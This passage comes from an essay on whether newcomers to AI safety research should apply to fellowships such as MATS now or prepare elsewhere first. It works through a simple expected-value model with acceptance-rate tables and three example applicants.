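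Newcomers were getting more modest advice face to face. For *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) gathered suggestions mainly at a conference in Oxford that September and summed them up as "Do things. Ideally with other people." Other people matter because they quickly point out a beginner's mistaken views. A newcomer could follow that advice in a fellowship, a doctorate or a few evenings a week, so it is not much help in choosing between them. In early December, Garg reported in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* that he had spent several months applying for short research posts in AI safety, mostly without success.

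### For whom the advice changed

| Advice | Mainly for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, late 2024 | People finishing a fellowship without a plan | Do both |
| *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* | Students considering a doctorate | Enter now; doctorate if that fails |
| 80,000 Hours, career review as of August 2026 | Aspiring technical researchers | Prepare elsewhere, unless already a strong engineer |
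| 80,000 Hours, survey of leaders, 2025 | People outside technical research | Do both |
| 80,000 Hours adviser's guide | Newcomers in general | Enter now; a year elsewhere if necessary |
| LessWrong post, November 2025 | Rejected applicants with savings | Enter now without a program |
| Replies to that post | Graduates, and people who need an income | Prepare elsewhere or do both |
| Rodriguez, November 2026 | People with experience in other fields | Enter now |

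The advice has not reverted for people who could win a fellowship. None of the main texts recommends turning one down for an outside job. The Lancaster commenter recommends a doctorate but accepts doing fellowships along the way. If Ruth gets an offer from MATS, almost everyone cited here would expect her to take it.

Advisers are now more likely to tell rejected applicants to get an ordinary job, particularly if they have just graduated or have little money. Some advisers said this before 2025, but it now applies to many more people because the programs reject so many. Advisers usually suggest that these applicants keep doing safety work in the evenings and apply again, rather than set AI safety aside for five years.

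Advice to experienced people has moved further toward direct entry. In 2025 advisers were already telling them that a short course could be enough, and by the end of 2026 Rodriguez was asking them to apply within the month. They have the least to gain from waiting because they have already done the preparation. It is less clear whether employers will take many more of them, since many interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* found the move into the field unusually hard.

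## A worked comparison of entering now and preparing first

Most of this advice depends on how likely a newcomer is to get in, how much time she loses by trying, and how much better placed she would be after a few years elsewhere. Advisers rarely put numbers on these factors. A small model illustrates how they trade off for Ruth. Its inputs are invented unless a source is named.

Suppose that only the work Ruth does in the next T years can affect how AI turns out. If she enters the field now, she produces one unit of useful work a year.

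| Symbol | Meaning | First case |
|---|---|---|
| T | Years in which her work counts | 5 |
| s | Years lost to applying | 0.5 |
| p | Chance of a fellowship place | To be found |
| q | Chance that the place leads to a job | 0.8 |
| k | Years of preparation elsewhere | 3 |
| r | Chance of a safety job after that | 0.3 |
| b | Her yearly output in that job | 1.5 |

If Ruth starts preparing at once, her expected output is

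r·b·(T − k) = 0.3 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.9

If she applies first, she has a chance of pq of getting a job that lasts for the remaining T − s years. If that fails, she prepares elsewhere as before but starts half a year late. Her expected output is

pq(T − s) + (1 − pq)·r·b·(T − s − k) = 0.675 + 3.06p

This is more than 0.9 only if p is above about 7 percent. With T = 15, preparing at once gives 5.4 and applying first gives 5.175 + 7.46p, so the threshold falls to about 3 percent. It falls because a successful attempt brings ten more years of work than before, while a failed one still loses half a year at an expected 0.45 units a year.

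The 5.5 percent acceptance rate at MATS falls between the two thresholds. Ruth could stop everything for six months to apply only there. With average chances, this would be slightly worse than preparing at once if T is 5 (0.84 against 0.9) and slightly better if T is 15 (5.59 against 5.4).

This reverses the usual argument, in which short timelines favor direct entry. Because r is so low, Ruth can expect only 0.45 units a year even after preparing, so a job now is better at any T, and a longer T gives her more years in it. If r were 0.8, she could expect 1.2 units a year after preparing. The threshold would then be about 28 percent with T = 5, and with T = 15 even a guaranteed place would not justify the lost six months.

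The answer therefore depends heavily on r, which nobody seems to have measured. Programs count some of their alumni, but nobody has tracked how many of the people who left to prepare elsewhere came back. b is just as uncertain. If b were 10, the low end of Richard Ngo's 2019 guess, preparing would be worth 6 units with T = 5, more than a guaranteed job today.

q is probably too high, because it comes from placement rates that count independent research as success. If q is instead set to 49 percent, the share of surveyed MATS alumni who were employed or interning in alignment or control, the first threshold rises from 7 to about 12 percent.

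### Why three applications are not three separate chances

Ruth would presumably apply to more than one program. If three programs each accepted 5.5 percent of applicants and decided independently, her chance of getting at least one place would be 1 − 0.945³, or about 16 percent, which is well above 7 percent.

But the decisions aren't independent, because the programs look for similar things and some use the same evidence. The student yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, explains that Astra accepts the coding score and references from a MATS application, so a weak reference could hurt an applicant at both programs.

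MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows how unequal applicants' chances of an offer are. It divides the empirical-track applicants for summer 2026 into fifths by application score and gives the share of each fifth that mentors ranked. About 73 percent of the ranked applicants on that track got an offer. Multiplying each fifth's ranked share by that rate gives a rough chance of an offer, which can be used to estimate the chance of at least one offer from three programs like MATS.

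| Fifth, by score | Ranked by a mentor | Estimated chance of an offer | At least one offer from three programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.9% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Second | 2.7% | 2.0% | 6% |
| Third | 3.0% | 2.2% | 6% |
| Fourth | 8.4% | 6.1% | 17% |
| Highest | 28.7% | 21% | About 50% |

The last column averages about 16 percent, compared with 18 percent if everyone on the track had the same chance at each program. That drop is small, but the true one is probably larger, because people with the same score also differ in ways that would affect their chances at all three programs. The bigger problem is that few people have a chance close to the average. Even with three applications, people in the bottom three-fifths remain below the 7 percent threshold.

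The programs don't all agree on applicants, though. MATS rejected yeedrag after a work test, while Astra and ERA both made offers, even though yeedrag believed ERA accepted only about 1 percent of applicants.

### Applying without stopping work

All these thresholds come from the half-year delay. If Ruth applies in the evenings while she works or studies, a rejection costs her no delay, so s is zero and applying first beats preparing at once by

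pq × [T − r·b·(T − k)]

The part in brackets is how much better taking a job now is than preparing. If it is positive, any chance of a place makes applying worthwhile. If it is negative, as it would be if Ngo's guess were right, Ruth can turn the offer down and carry on preparing. So in this model, applying first is never worse than preparing first. In the first case, with p at 5.5 percent, applying alongside a job is worth 1.08 units, against 0.84 for stopping work to apply and 0.9 for not applying.

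Applications seem to fit around other commitments. By yeedrag's count, the MATS application took 22 hours, Astra 17.5, LASR 4 and ERA 3.5. Three other programs brought the total for seven applications to about 63 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work, excluding the final LASR interview, which yeedrag declined after getting into Astra. Even if Ruth lost that whole week and a half, the threshold in the first case would be only about 0.4 percent.

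Applicants spend most of the half year waiting. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS opened applications on May 12, closed them on June 7 and told applicants the result between late July and early August. Someone who quit a job in May to concentrate on applying would have spent much of the summer waiting for a decision, when they could have kept the job and resigned in August after getting a place.

She could also try again, since MATS runs three cohorts a year and three years of preparation would give her up to nine chances to apply. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2 percent of returning applicants and 6.2 percent of first-timers. The relative gap was smaller among empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors, at 25.9 percent against 14.6 percent. Part of the gap may come from who chooses to reapply, so Ruth shouldn't expect a second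 attempt to more than double her chances.

Alex Lawsen told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that people often test a career without trying hard enough to fail. They hold something back, so they can't tell from a poor result whether the work suits them. Ruth runs the same risk in applying on the side if she writes her application in a tired hour after work. To avoid it, she has to put in the full sixty hours, which is manageable over a couple of months.

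### Other models of the same choice

A university freshman makes a much stronger case for preparation in *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, comparing sprinting into technical research with investing in foundations. The freshman values sprinting at 5 units and investing at 0 if timelines are short, and sprinting at 2 and investing at 50 if they are medium. With even odds, investing has an expected value of 25 units and sprinting 3.5. The freshman would have to be more than about 91 percent sure of short timelines for sprinting to be the better choice.

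The freshman says the numbers are made up, and nearly all of the result comes from the 50 units assigned to investing under medium timelines. If that value were 5, sprinting would win above 37.5 percent. The model also leaves out the chance of rejection and the option of investing while applying, so it reduces a question about Ruth's next few months to an all-or-nothing choice.

Lawsen's estimate that a six-year delay must slightly more than double a person's usefulness to be worthwhile is closer to the model here. He uses a range of AGI dates instead of a single T, which is more realistic, but he leaves out the chance of failing to get a job on either path. That chance matters more to Ruth than the exact shape of the forecast.

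*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* uses the example of Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10 percent of her income to charity and has saved enough for six months without work. Each month of searching costs her salary and donations, and yields some number of suitable openings, each with a small chance of an offer. The search is worthwhile if the expected gain from those openings exceeds the month's cost. If Alice places a high value on doing the work herself, an attempt that will probably fail can still be rational.

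The post then considers how her attempt affects the field. If Alice gets the job, the field gains only the difference between her and the next-best applicant. Where applicants are fairly similar, that difference is too small to make up for her pay cut and lost donations. Where a few people are enormously better than the rest, a large pool is useful because it is more likely to contain one of them. But in the post's example of this second case, the best number of applicants for the field is around 11,600, while individuals have a reason to keep applying until there are more than 178,000.

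Those figures depend on guesses about how talent is distributed, which the post says nobody has measured. They are also far above the 2,203 people who applied to MATS in the summer of 2026, so even on these assumptions it isn't obvious that the field has too many applicants yet. The post's practical advice to people in Alice's position holds up better. It tells them to apply for a few jobs before leaving their current one, and not to quit if a major funder refuses them a grant for the transition. Setting s to zero leads to the same conclusion.

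### What the model leaves out

The model undervalues direct entry in one respect, because it fixes a direct entrant's output at one unit a year, when people also learn on the job. If Ruth's output rose to 1.5 units a year after three years in the field, the thresholds would fall from 7 to 6 percent and from 3 to 2 percent.

In another respect, the comparison is too favorable to direct entry. It subtracts the time Ruth spends applying but not the time spent on a fellowship that doesn't lead to a job. If she spent a year at MATS, found no job and then prepared for three years, only half a year of the five would be left.

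The model leaves out money. Six months without pay costs Ruth the same savings whether or not she gets a place, and someone with children may be unable to take the risk however high p is. Someone who needs a visa has no chance at a program that won't sponsor one, so fewer programs count toward p. The model also leaves out safety work done without a post, such as an evening project or useful volunteering. Including it would raise the value of the years spent preparing.

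Automation could change b in either direction. If AI systems took over most of what Ruth learned in those three years and b fell to 0.75, the first threshold would drop to about 3 percent. If employers came to value experienced judgment much more and b rose to 3, the threshold would be about 18 percent.

### Three people

Ruth has just graduated and has no job to give up, but half a year of applications would still take time she could use to prepare. Suppose her combined chance of a place is 4 percent, since she has never trained a neural network. With T = 5, applying full time is worth 0.80 units, preparing without applying is worth 0.90, and taking a software job while applying in the evenings is worth 1.03, so she should take the job and apply. She also shouldn't rule herself out. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got into an OpenAI stream with no machine-learning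 experience on their resume, though one success is little evidence of the odds.

Martin has been an engineer for five years and has already done the preparation. If he waited another three years with T = 5, he would have two useful years left instead of five, so the extra experience would have to make r·b two and a half times as high for waiting to break even. Even with T = 15, it would have to raise r·b by a quarter. He should apply now, for jobs as well as fellowships.

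Whether Martin should quit to do it is a separate question, and the model makes quitting look too easy to justify because it counts only his safety work. It leaves out half a year's salary, which Alice's model includes, and Martin may have a mortgage. On safety work alone, if his chance of a job is 30 percent when he applies from his current post, six months off would be worthwhile if it raised that to just over 33 percent. He can send the applications before quitting and see whether anyone replies.

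Ana is three years into a doctorate and has two to go. Suppose a year of her work today is worth one unit, and finishing would make her 1.5 times as productive and give her an 80 percent chance of a safety job. If a safety organization offers her a permanent job now, accepting is worth 5 units with T = 5, and finishing first is worth 3.6. With T = 15, accepting is worth 15 units and finishing first is worth 15.6, so her better option could depend on timelines.

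Her thesis topic could also affect the comparison. If it is a safety problem and her research is worth half a unit a year, finishing gains another unit, which nearly closes the gap when T = 5 and widens the lead for finishing when T = 15. None of this is a reason to leave before she has an offer, since she can apply while still on her stipend.
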